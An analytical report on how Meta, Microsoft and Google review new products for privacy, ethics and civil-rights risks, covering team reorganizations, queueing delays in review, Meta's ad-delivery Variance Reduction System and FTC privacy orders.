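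A right to appeal might have helped here where a veto would not, if staff outside the group that approved the document could use it. A child safety specialist who saw the draft could then have challenged the passage even after the lawyers had signed off. It is unclear whether Sinha, Davis or their teams took part in the approval.

### Product teams get the last word on privacy

A federal order requires Meta to review its products for privacy risks. Until 2025, risk assessors had to approve product updates before they could go out to billions of users, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, an NPR investigation carried by WYSU. This gave the assessors a veto, although senior executives could presumably overrule it.

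Meta began to change this in early 2025. The Information reported that, according to an internal post, privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches, and product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Executives said the reviews had slowed launches. According to TipRanks' summary of the report, Meta would also reconsider some of its past privacy decisions because certain practices had become "risk-averse." The change took away most of the reviewers' power to block launches in the hardest privacy disputes, leaving them mainly to advise.

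In May, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the risks and lists requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. People still review some projects, including those that involve new risks and those where the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team makes the final decision.

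Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks." His objection is consistent with the incentives of product teams, which gain from an early launch and bear only part of the harm. A current employee who worked close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible."

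Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and would audit them. Yet documents that NPR obtained showed that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Both may be true, because some updates in sensitive areas are trivial. For example, moving a button on a settings page for teenagers probably doesn't need review by a committee.

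Accounts also disagree about what the software does. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote in June 2025 that a tool for flagging legal and policy requirements did not make decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. If Sherman meant the system that NPR described, the dispute is partly about wording. Software that only lists requirements leaves the decision to a person, but that person is on the product team when no expert examines the project.

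On October 23, 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. The company did not say how many, according to *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025). *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025), citing the *New York Times*, reported over 100 layoffs, mostly of employees who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product privacy, told staff that standardized, automated reviews had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" than individual manual ones.

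He may be right about routine work. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* argues that the cuts could reflect a process that had matured. Meta's revenue nearly doubled between 2020 and 2024, and it hired and laid off many people during that time, so its early reviews may well have been inefficient. It is hard to tell whether the company lost capacity it needed without knowing how many reviewers remained or how much work the software had taken over.

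### How a novel product reaches an expert

Meta's main defense is that people still handle the hard cases. Under its October 2025 policy, AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would review products with "high or novel risk." In March 2026 Protti wrote that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms, and that AI now does some of this for them. The system also checks proposals and code while engineers are still working, and tracks hundreds of data protection laws. He wrote that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default."

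Saving experts for the hard cases is reasonable, because a reviewer who has to check a new font for Instagram captions has less time for a chatbot that talks to teenagers. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality would need to use more AI, but that people would still have to check it.

The difficulty is recognizing what is new about a product. Companies can write a question about whether a product collects location data because they already know that such data causes problems. It is much harder to write a question in advance that would identify the first chatbot to act as a teenager's girlfriend. If AI also fills in the forms, it may describe a new product in terms borrowed from old ones, and the product manager would have to notice and correct the mistake.

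Audits would not necessarily find these cases. Suppose Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and automates 90% of them, and that 300 of the projects are truly novel. If the questionnaire sends 270 of the novel projects to experts, the other 30 are among the 27,000 automated decisions. Auditors who examine a random 5% of those decisions will check 1,350 projects and can expect to find one or two of the 30, possibly after launch. Random checks are useful for estimating how often the software makes ordinary mistakes, but novel products are too rare for such checks to find many of them. Auditors would probably do better to examine the first few products from every new group, whether or not the questionnaire sent them to experts.

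Sending every novel product to experts would not settle who makes the final decision. Meta's companions reached experts in 2024, and those experts objected before or soon after the release. Protti's statement that experts focus on the hardest problems describes who examines a novel product. Under the 2025 changes, the product team can still have the last word on that product's privacy risks, so it could launch a new chatbot even after an expert recommended against it.

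The changes leave decisions about products and user data in the European Union with Meta's headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement that NPR saw. A reviewer's objection might therefore stop a product in Europe that goes ahead in the United States. Comparing the two outcomes could show how much where the decision is made matters, but stricter European law would explain some of the difference. Better evidence would be a record of how often Meta's product teams launch against an expert's written recommendation, and who signs off when they do.

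## What happens when central review teams are cut or moved into product groups

A company can weaken its reviewers without changing their formal powers, by employing fewer of them or having them report to the people whose products they review. Between 2022 and 2024, Microsoft, Meta and Google each broke up at least one central team, one that served the whole company and didn't report to a product group. Many of the staff became embedded reviewers, who work inside a product group and answer to its managers. Some joined the groups building their companies' newest products, so it isn't clear that review of those products got worse.

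### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. One of its tools was a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product could cause harm. According to Platformer, the team had more recently been identifying the risks of adding OpenAI's technology across Microsoft's products.

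In October 2022 Microsoft reduced the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the decision in a recorded meeting. He said the pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models to customers "at a very high speed." An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm Microsoft's products had already done to society. Montgomery refused, but he said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, and that product teams would take over more of the work the "central hub" had done.

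The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. On March 6, 2023, they learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all, during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company.

The two cuts may have had different causes. Montgomery's recorded explanation covers the first, and it is unusually good evidence because he was talking to his own staff rather than to the public. By the time of the second, the team's work had officially moved elsewhere. Meyer (2023) observed in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that roles that look redundant are an obvious target during layoffs.

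Even the first explanation does not establish the executives' motive. Executives in a hurry might want ethicists sitting beside the engineers so that advice arrives sooner, but they might also want fewer people in a position to slow a launch, and Montgomery's remarks are consistent with both motives.

Bing Image Creator, the text-to-image tool that the team had warned about, launched in its test countries in the same month as the first cut. In its memo, the team discussed the copying of artists' styles and questioned OpenAI's new terms, which gave users "full ownership rights" to the images they generated. The team also said that few artists had probably agreed to the use of their work as training data, and warned that artists' complaints would damage Microsoft's brand.

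The two fixes the memo proposed would have taken very different amounts of work. Engineers could probably have blocked the names of living artists fairly quickly, although users could still have described a style without naming anyone. A marketplace for artists' work would have been a new business, and Microsoft could reasonably have declined to build one before a test launch. The block on names is therefore the better measure of the team's influence, and employees say the tool launched without it. Microsoft says the memo led to other changes and to further work by its responsible AI staff, but it is hard to say how much the reviewers achieved without knowing what those changes were.

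### Did Microsoft have fewer reviewers?

Microsoft's main defense was that it had more people working on responsible AI than before. Its *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) put the number at nearly 350, 129 of them full time, and said that closing the ethics and society team had affected seven people. The company had moved other former members into its user research and design teams. It had also invested in the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to models such as GPT-4.

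The total number of people working on responsible AI at Microsoft kept growing. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that more than half of the 400 worked on it full time, so the full-time staff had grown from 129 to over 200 in about a year.

Critics objected to what the total included. Center for AI Policy's *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) estimated that the 400 people, many of them part-time, amounted to about 300 full-time jobs, or at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. Nobody has established what the right share would be. A more serious problem is that the total includes people in policy, research and sales, so it can't be used to tell how many of them examine products before launch.

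Some of the embedded staff also have limited time. Microsoft describes its Responsible AI Champs as employees whose leaders nominate them and who advise colleagues in addition to their full-time roles. In the weeks before a launch, a champion has to divide the same hours between both jobs, and the leader who nominated them probably cares more about the main one.

Microsoft and its former employees can both be right. The company had more people with some responsibility for AI ethics, even though it no longer had the team that specialized in turning principles into product design. It also kept central review through its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules and reviews sensitive uses.

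### The reorganizations at Meta and Google

Meta's Responsible Innovation team started in 2018. It had around two dozen members when the company disbanded it in September 2022 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). They included engineers and people with backgrounds in civil rights and ethics (Engadget, *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*).

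The team advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter potential partners by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. A dating service was a different kind of product from a social network, so the example shows that review can reach new ventures. But it was an easy case, because anyone with civil-rights experience would recognize the problem with a race filter, and leaving out a feature usually takes less work than building a safeguard.

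A Meta spokesperson said the company's resources would be better spent on issue-specific teams, according to IT World Canada. Meta was also cutting costs. It had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, while investing $10 billion in the metaverse, its project to build shared virtual worlds. It planned to reassign most of the team but didn't guarantee everyone a job.

Issue-specific teams can develop more expertise than a general ethics team. But a company creates an issue-specific team only after somebody has recognized the issue and persuaded managers to fund the team. A general team is most useful before that happens, as in the years when Meta had no researcher dedicated to children's safety in virtual-reality software.

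In November 2023 Meta broke up a second team, Responsible AI. Reuters reported that most members would join the generative AI group Meta had formed in February, and Verdict reported that the others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said the change would help it "better scale to meet our future needs." IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* quoted a company representative as saying that the staff would keep supporting responsible AI work across Meta. In TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that Meta may have made the change because it expected new AI laws within a year, which would make legal compliance more pressing than ethical advice.

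The dispute over Meta's AI companions began weeks later, and the objections that became public came from child safety and policy staff outside the generative AI group. Former Responsible AI staff may also have objected in messages that were never made public, but they would have been arguing with their own bosses.

Google's reorganization was more mixed. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that in early 2024 Jen Gennai left the Responsible Innovation team, which had reviewed the chatbot Bard, and Google moved 90% of the team into trust and safety. These reviewers still worked in a central function, but one that mostly deals with abuse. Gennai's team had a broader brief. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* lists human rights, user research and racial justice among the team's fields of expertise.

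Later that year, Google moved a separate set of Responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." DeepMind was building Gemini, the company's main AI priority. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said the changes would clarify who was accountable, and he announced standard launch requirements for AI features at the same time. Those requirements could matter more than which division the reviewers belong to, because they apply even to product groups without a reviewer.

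Microsoft, Meta and Google were all hurrying into new markets when they made these changes. That timing is equally consistent with the suspicion that companies remove reviewers when a new product becomes urgent and with the companies' explanation that they were moving reviewers to the new products, where they were most needed. Meta's 2022 cut is the hardest to square with the companies' explanation, because Meta was saving money and did not announce that it was moving reviewers to its newest product.

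### How a small cut leads to a long wait

Cutting a central team also affects how long reviews take, and the effect can be far larger than the cut. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a team that handles one review at a time:

*average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)*

Capacity is the number of reviews the team can finish in a week, and arrivals are the number of requests it receives. The result is the average number of weeks from request to finished review. Suppose the reviewers at the hypothetical messaging company can finish seven a week:

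| Requests per week | Share of capacity in use | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86% | 1 week |
| 6.5 | 93% | 2 weeks |
| 6.8 | 97% | 5 weeks |
| 6.9 | 99% | 10 weeks |

Going from 6 requests a week to 6.8 adds 13% more work but raises the average review time from one week to five. The work on each review still takes a seventh of a week, less than one working day, and the rest is waiting. If requests stay at 6 but staff cuts reduce capacity from 7 to 6.2, or by 11%, the average also rises to five weeks. If capacity falls below 6, the backlog grows without limit and the formula no longer applies.

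The delay occurs because requests arrive irregularly. Reviewers can't save spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one, so every burst of requests creates a backlog. A team with some slack soon clears it, but a team with almost none is still working through it when the next burst arrives.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average and that review lengths vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the team takes requests in order and that nobody gives up waiting. Real queues differ from this model. The average wait before a review starts would be half as long if every review took the same amount of time, and longer if product groups all tried to launch before the same conference. Five weeks is also a long-run average. If the team starts with no backlog, the average wait would take about a year to reach half that length,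 so managers might conclude in the first few months that the cut had done no harm.

Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012) describes a real queue of this kind at a large drug company. Scientists waited three to four months for the results of animal tests that took little more than a week. The company judged the testing department by how efficiently it used its resources, so the department kept itself fully occupied. In surveys of managers taking executive courses, the average product-development manager kept staff busy more than 98% of the time. The manufacturer 3M scheduled its product developers at 85% of capacity. The seven-review team would have an average wait of about seven weeks at 98% and less than one week at 85%.

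Long waits give product groups a reason to avoid review. The group in the earlier incentives example wanted a review only if it took less than three weeks, so it would accept a one-week review and skip a five-week one. The product's risk and the reviewers' skill are the same in both cases. A long wait also strengthens the group's case to senior managers, because a five-week delay for less than a day's work is hard to defend.

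When some groups avoid review, the wait gets shorter for everyone else. The company could then see quick reviews and conclude that it has enough reviewers, while the groups that would lose the most from a delay go unreviewed. These are likely to include groups racing a rival to release a new product. To notice the problem, the company would have to count the launches that were never submitted for review.

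*Six Myths* suggests adding capacity where staff are more than 70% busy, limiting the number of active projects, and rewarding the testing department for prompt results. Rewarding promptness is riskier in product review, because reviewers can finish sooner by asking fewer questions. Reviewing new products first would need no extra staff, but older products would wait longer.

Microsoft's ethics and society team advised on design and didn't run a compulsory queue, so the formula doesn't describe it. When the team shrank, it could simply help fewer products. Microsoft's central review of sensitive uses fits the formula better. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) says the program has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, almost a quarter of which arrived in the year to June 2026. Submissions would wait longer only if review capacity failed to keep up, and these totals don't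 show whether it did.

### What each arrangement is good at

Embedded reviewers usually know the product better. They hear about an idea before anyone has filled in a form, and they can try each version as engineers build it. The product group is also less likely to have to wait while they review other groups' products. Embedding would therefore help with the late involvement and mismatched test versions described in the interview studies. Microsoft made a related argument for embedding, saying that no single team or discipline could meet its objectives and that it had copied the model from its own privacy, security and accessibility programs.

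The main drawback of moving reviewers into product groups is that they lose independence. Their new manager wants the product to launch, and may decide their pay and promotion. Even without pressure, a reviewer who has shared a group's deadlines for a year may come to see a risk the way the group does.

Central teams are independent of product groups, but they still depend on senior executives, who can dissolve them, and on a chief executive who may want the product. A product group that found a central team annoying has no reason to protest when it is dissolved. Gennai's team at Google was central, and she still overruled the two reviewers who wanted to block Bard.

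There is little evidence on whether review works better in a central team or inside product groups, and the most useful comes from outside the technology industry. *Risk Management—the Revealing Hand* (Kaplan and Mikes, 2016) draws on seven case studies of risk management. Three banks used both arrangements. A central group checked compliance and oversaw risk independently, while a separate group of experienced risk managers worked inside the business and advised it day to day. The chief risk officer of one bank said the risk function he inherited had been "so independent as to be totally irrelevant." Its staff had criticized decisions after the business made them.

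At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds unmanned spacecraft, the risk staff could influence whether a project went ahead and knew enough to challenge engineers on technical details. A reviewer can therefore be both powerful and knowledgeable, but a company with hundreds of products would need many such experts. At the toymaker LEGO and the electricity company Hydro One, risk managers had no formal say in decisions, but they ran discussions across departments, and managers changed their spending in response.

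These cases can't show which arrangement is better for a technology company. Kaplan and Mikes chose organizations whose risk programs had lasted at least five years and had active support from top management, which many ethics workers say they lack. Without failed programs for comparison, the study can't show that using both arrangements caused the banks' success. Banks also face regulators who demand an independent risk function. Kaplan and Mikes warn against universal prescriptions.

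One of their conclusions, that an organization should check for risks as often as its risks change, does carry over well. A spacecraft's main risks are largely known after the first project meeting, so a yearly review can be enough, while an investment bank's risks can change with every trade. A chatbot is somewhere in between. If its builders replace the underlying model every few months, a central team's single review before launch will soon be outdated, and an embedded reviewer has an advantage.

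Outside observers of the Microsoft and Meta reorganizations also favored combining embedded and central review. Kashyap Kompella, an industry analyst quoted by TechTarget, advises companies to involve ethics staff in product development while keeping risk, legal and compliance oversight separate. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School, told Meyer that Microsoft's embedded ethics work was "probably not long-term stable" without the central team. This is expert opinion, but the reasoning is plausible. When an embedded reviewer leaves, the product manager decides whether to hire another, and without a central team there may be nobody to object if the job stays empty.

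### Products that have no group yet

Embedding reviewers works only where there is a product group for them to join, and a venture that a few engineers start on their own may have no budget for a reviewer. Meta's generative AI group was nine months old and already releasing products when Meta moved its Responsible AI staff into it.

Some risks span several product groups. Microsoft's ethics and society team was studying what would happen as OpenAI's models spread through the company's search engine, office software and other products. A reviewer embedded in one of those product groups would see only some of the effects. One employee said the team's closure left a gap in the "holistic design" of AI products.

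A central team can cover both cases if it hears about them. It could lend a reviewer to every new group for the first six months and continue to set that reviewer's pay, so that the group's managers could not. The reviewer would get early access without depending on the people under review. Once the group was established, the company could hire a permanent embedded reviewer and move the first one to the next new group.

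This arrangement depends on having people free when a new group appears. In the queue example, the team that finished reviews in a week had 14% of its capacity unused. An executive looking for savings could easily mistake that unused capacity for overstaffing, particularly in a year when the company starts few new products.

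## Civil-rights review at Meta and its ties to advertising

Another small central team at Meta worked on civil rights from 2020 until early 2025. It came out of an outside audit that began while the company was facing lawsuits over discriminatory advertising. The auditors asked Meta to screen every new product for discrimination, but the company's legal settlements over discrimination covered only ads.

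### From lawsuits over ads to an audit

Several lawsuits alleged that Facebook's tools for choosing who saw an ad let advertisers hide housing, job and credit offers from people because of their race, sex or age. In March 2019 the company settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Communications Workers of America, the American Civil Liberties Union and private plaintiffs. Under the settlement, anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit in the United States would have to use a separate system with no targeting by age, gender or ZIP code. Facebook also stopped offering these advertisers its "Lookalike" tool, which found users who resembled their existing customers. Its replacement, Special Ad Audiences, found users with similar online behavior without considering those three factors.

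Most of these changes concerned targeting, the advertiser's choice of audience. Facebook's software still chose which people in that audience saw the ad, a step known as delivery. An advertiser might ask to reach every adult in a city, but the software might show the ad mostly to men because it predicted that men would click. In the same month as the settlement, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with discriminating in delivery as well as targeting.

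Civil-rights groups and some members of Congress had already pressed the company to accept an outside audit, which began in May 2018. Laura Murphy, a veteran civil-rights advocate, led it with Megan Cacace, a civil-rights lawyer. In *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (2020), they credited the company with real progress but called its approach "too reactive and piecemeal."

The audit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, so it left out Instagram, WhatsApp and the company's virtual-reality headsets. Advertising was a small part of it. The auditors listed 117 recommendations and actions, of which six concerned ads and 37 concerned elections and the census.

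### What the auditors wanted for new products

During the audit, Facebook agreed to add civil-rights questions to some of its existing product reviews for teams working on ads, elections, algorithmic fairness and the News Feed. All but one of these reviews were voluntary, and a team building something outside those four areas might never see the questions.

Murphy and Cacace wanted compulsory screening of all products by a central team that could pause or stop a launch until the company had dealt with the team's concerns. The reviewers would come from outside the product teams, and their job performance would depend on finding risks. Murphy and Cacace also warned that a new vice president of civil rights could not do all this without a team.

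Checks on AI were voluntary too. Facebook had a tool, Fairness Flow, that tested whether a model was equally accurate for different groups, but not every team could use it. Voluntary guidance helped at least one new product, a video-calling device called Portal. Its camera followed people around the room, and Facebook noticed that it tracked some genders and skin tones less well. Following its fairness guidelines, the company built more representative test data and improved the camera. Facebook supplied this example, and the auditors said they could not judge how well the fairness programs worked.

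Meta (2021) reported on its response in November 2021. It said the civil-rights team began in October 2020. Roy Austin, the new vice president, had joined in January 2021 and now led nine full-time employees. The company said it had implemented 65 of the 117 items. It listed "comprehensive and mandatory" screening of all products as in progress, but noted in a footnote that it had not decided whether to make the screening mandatory. It was still evaluating compulsory bias checks for AI.

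*An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress*, Austin's 2023 report, reports 97 items as implemented or ongoing, 11 as in progress and three as under evaluation. Meta had declined the other six, up from two in 2021. Austin didn't name them, so it is unclear whether compulsory screening was among them.

### How Meta adjusts who sees an ad

The dispute over delivery ended in 2022, when Meta settled with the Department of Justice, which represented HUD. Meta agreed to drop Special Ad Audiences and build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes who sees an ad while the ad is running. It counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears to a user, and works as follows:

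1. The advertiser labels an ad as housing, employment or credit. Meta looks for unlabeled ads on these subjects and refuses to run them.
2. VRS identifies a reference audience, made up of users who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any ad on Meta's services in the past 30 days. It calculates what share of all those ad impressions went to each demographic group.
3. Once enough people have seen the new ad, VRS calculates each group's share of its impressions. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.
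4. VRS measures the gap between the two sets of shares, which Meta calls variance.
5. It raises or lowers the amount the ad bids to appear in front of particular users, so that groups below their reference share see the ad more often and groups above it see the ad less.
6. It repeats the measurement and adjustment until the campaign ends.

For gender, the calculation is

*variance = ½ × (gap in women's share + gap in men's share)*

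If women make up 50% of the reference and receive 60% of the ad's impressions, the gaps for women and men are each 10 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 10%. For race, the system adds up the gaps for Black users, Hispanic users, White users and everyone else, and again takes half.

The adjustment works through the auction Meta holds whenever it has space for an ad. Each ad's total score is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. Suppose an apartment ad has a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05. Its total score is 0.25, so it loses to a rival with 0.28. If VRS raises the bid to $12, the total score becomes 0.29 and the apartment ad wins.

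Under the settlement, 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions must have a variance of no more than 10% by gender, and 81% must meet the same limit by race. The targets do not apply to ads with fewer than 300 impressions.

Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, gave these dates for the system's introduction:

| Ads | Start | Required by the settlement? |
|---|---|---|
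| US housing | January 2023 | Yes |
| US employment and credit | October 2023 | No |
| Canadian housing and employment | Planned for the end of October 2023 | No |

### Fewer people reached, at a higher cost

One large gap in the settlement's targets is that they count impressions, not people, as Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women have equal shares of the impressions. The ad would have a variance of zero against an evenly split reference.

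The targets also give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race while leaving the largest 19% of ads unadjusted. To estimate the effect, Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 political ads from 2024 as a stand-in for housing ads. The largest 19% of those ads accounted for 79% of all impressions. The researchers found that the settlement would allow Meta to spare its large advertisers, but they did not find that Meta does so.

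They then tested the system by running two copies of each ad, one labeled as housing and one unlabeled. Real housing ads must carry the label, so the researchers used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy had a $20 budget and ran for a day. They drew their audiences from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They ran the six ads to three audiences, with separate tests for race and gender, for a total of 36 pairs.

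VRS narrowed the racial gaps. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 unlabeled ads and below 10% in all 18 labeled ones. Most of the gender gaps were already small. But the labeled ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. These are nearly the same result, because each ad's budget was fixed, so reaching fewer people raised the cost per person.

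In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, the labeled copy reached fewer people in both groups. Imana and colleagues call this leveling down: making access more equal by reducing it for the group that had more, without increasing it for the group that had less. For a housing ad, that could mean fewer men hear about an apartment, with no increase in the number of women who do.

The evidence that VRS narrows gaps is a little weaker than it looks. Outsiders can't see Meta's reference shares, so Imana and colleagues estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that VRS had adjusted. This method assumes that the system hits its target on average, which makes it look more accurate. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on that estimate, but all the test ads were small, so the experiments can't establish how Meta treats large campaigns.

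The loss of reach was probably avoidable. Imana and colleagues also divided the $20 into four equal budgets, one for each combination of race and gender. This split usually reached more people in every group than VRS did, at a lower cost per person. Few advertisers know the race of their audience, but Meta already estimates it and could divide the budget for them.

Meta's main evidence for the system is that an outside reviewer verified in 2023 that it met the agreed standards. This doesn't contradict the experiments, because an ad can meet the standards and still reach fewer people. Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the figures it uses to check the calculations. The reviewer runs no test ads and receives no information about costs.

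### A remedy for the product in the complaint

Meta deserves some credit for extending VRS to job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require. But the system appears to do much less for them. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under different labels and measured the share of impressions that went to Black users:

| Label on the ad | Share of impressions to Black users |
|---|---|
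| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Estimated reference share | 42% |

Only the housing label brought the ad close to the reference. The test used one ad and three audiences, so the size of the difference could change with other ads. But Meta says the system is the same for all three categories, and the obvious difference is that the settlement sets targets only for housing.

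The earlier history follows the same pattern. The 2019 lawsuits were mainly about targeting, and so were the changes made under the settlement. Meta changed ad delivery only after HUD's charge and a second settlement, and VRS started almost four years after that charge. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) notes that even within housing ads, VRS covers race and gender but not disability or national origin.

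Fixing discrimination in response to complaints leaves new products less protected, because nobody has complained about them yet. A fix designed for one product also may not work for another. Suppose a user asks the hypothetical messaging company's chatbot where to look for an apartment, and it suggests different neighborhoods to people whose names suggest different races. VRS could not correct this, because the chatbot's answer involves no advertiser, bid or auction. Fair-housing law might still apply, but somebody would have to notice the pattern, which no single user could see, and bring a new case.

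A narrow remedy gives the company a number to meet and outsiders something to check, whereas a general promise to consider civil rights in every product is hard to enforce. But remedies can be broader. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement requires a review of every new or modified product.

### The team's work on newer products

The civil-rights team tried to extend its work to products that no lawsuit had named. Its main attempt was Project Height, a framework to help product teams look for civil-rights problems from a product's first idea through its launch and later changes. Staff from Reality Labs, Meta's headset division, helped develop it in 2021, so the team probably intended it to cover virtual reality.

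The team also held weekly office hours and trained Meta's product lawyers. Training the lawyers was a sensible use of nine people's time. A new product group may never have heard of the civil-rights team, but it takes its first legal questions to a product lawyer, who could recognize a problem and call the team.

Project Height was still a pilot in early 2023. By then Meta had disbanded the Responsible Innovation team, one of the project's partners, and that November it broke up another partner, the Responsible AI team. Losing them would have made the framework harder to run because it relied on several central teams, although some former members may have continued to help.

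On virtual reality, Austin's 2023 report mentions more inclusive avatars, talks with civil-rights groups about how to govern virtual worlds, and educational experiences about Martin Luther King Jr. These are improvements to the product, and the report doesn't describe a civil-rights review of Horizon Worlds. Meta could not learn from better avatars whether Black users or women suffered more harassment there.

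The AI work described in the report includes a public dataset for testing whether models work equally well for different people. Meta had also formed a group to study why its systems made offensive associations. After Facebook's software labeled a video of Black men "primates," Austin's team helped get the company to apologize and investigate, according to Axios' *Meta's civil rights chief aims to "turn the knob" for good* (2022). In that case the team was responding to harm from a product already in use.

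The 2023 report does not mention generative AI or smart glasses. Generative AI could have been too new to include, since Meta had only formed its generative AI group that February, but the company had sold smart glasses since 2021. However, the report is a list of highlights and would be unlikely to include confidential advice to a product lawyer. In an earlier interview with NPR, Austin said his team was giving input on the products Meta built and included people who understood AI. The team may have advised on both products, but there is too little public evidence to say how much advice it gave or whether anyone followed it.

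The size of Austin's team must have limited its work in any case. It had nine full-time employees in late 2021, and by early 2023 more than 50,000 Meta employees had taken the company's civil-rights training. If even a small fraction of them had asked for advice, they would have overwhelmed the team.

### How the team ended

Austin announced on January 10, 2025, that he was leaving Meta. Axios (2025) called his the first notable departure since the company closed its fact-checking operation, loosened its restrictions on hate speech and ended its diversity programs, all in the same week.

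The evidence that Meta ended its civil-rights team as part of the decision to end its diversity programs is mostly timing. Axios' *Meta kills DEI programs* (2025) reports that a staff memo attributed the end of the diversity programs to changes in American law and policy. Those programs covered matters such as hiring, training and the choice of suppliers. The civil-rights team's product work was separate, and a company could keep it while changing how it hires.

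In his farewell post, Austin wrote that members of his team would "continue their work" in different parts of the company, according to The Verge's *Meta's head of civil rights is leaving*. This suggests that Meta broke up the central team but kept at least some of its staff. Their independence depends on whether they now report to product managers, an arrangement Murphy and Cacace had wanted to avoid.

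Civil-rights groups had long supported the team but doubted that Meta gave it enough power. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021) commended the company for the audit but urged Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders to "fully empower" Austin's team and give it the necessary resources. Outside groups quoted by NPR also said Meta was still falling short. In its 2023 report, Meta said it was still making progress on civil rights and remained the only major technology company with a vice president for the subject.

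When Austin left, the settlement still required Meta to run VRS on housing ads and to show an outside reviewer the results. No such requirement covered Project Height, and Meta could end it without telling anyone outside the company.

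## Where outside rules require review of new products: privacy orders, banks and self-driving cars

Unlike Project Height, Meta's privacy reviews are compulsory. A federal order requires one before the company releases anything new that uses people's data. Banks in the European Union must similarly review new financial products. Uber's self-driving group faced almost no such requirement in Arizona in 2018, when one of its test cars killed a pedestrian.

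These cases help show which kinds of rules bring a new product before a reviewer and what the reviewer can then do about it. They can't isolate the effect of making review mandatory, because the industries differ in too many other ways.

### The orders against Google and Facebook

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began to mention new products in its privacy orders after the launch of Google Buzz went badly. Google added Buzz, a social network, to its email service in 2010, and a campaign group soon complained to the agency. Under a 2011 settlement, Google had to set up a privacy program covering "new and existing products and services," the first such program the agency had required, according to Proskauer's *FTC-Google Settlement Marks Two Firsts in FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2011). The FTC also required independent audits every two years for 20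 years.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011) contains nearly identical language for Facebook. When that order became final, the FTC warned in its *Statement of the Commission* (2012) that each violation could bring a penalty of up to $16,000.

Both orders mentioned new products, but the requirement was a program "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks. A company could appoint a privacy officer, train its staff, pass its audits and still never look closely at a particular launch.

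In 2019 the government accused Facebook of violating its privacy order, partly by failing to maintain an adequate privacy program, and the company agreed to a $5 billion settlement. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) then added a product review requirement. Before Facebook introduces any "new or modified product, service, or practice" that uses people's information, it must assess the privacy risks, the safeguards and whether users get enough notice, and write down the result.

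The order requires a longer report for riskier products. Its first example of a riskier product is "a completely new product, service, or practice" that has never had a review. Other examples include products for minors and products that use health or biometric information. The report must list any known safeguard that the company decided against and give the reason.

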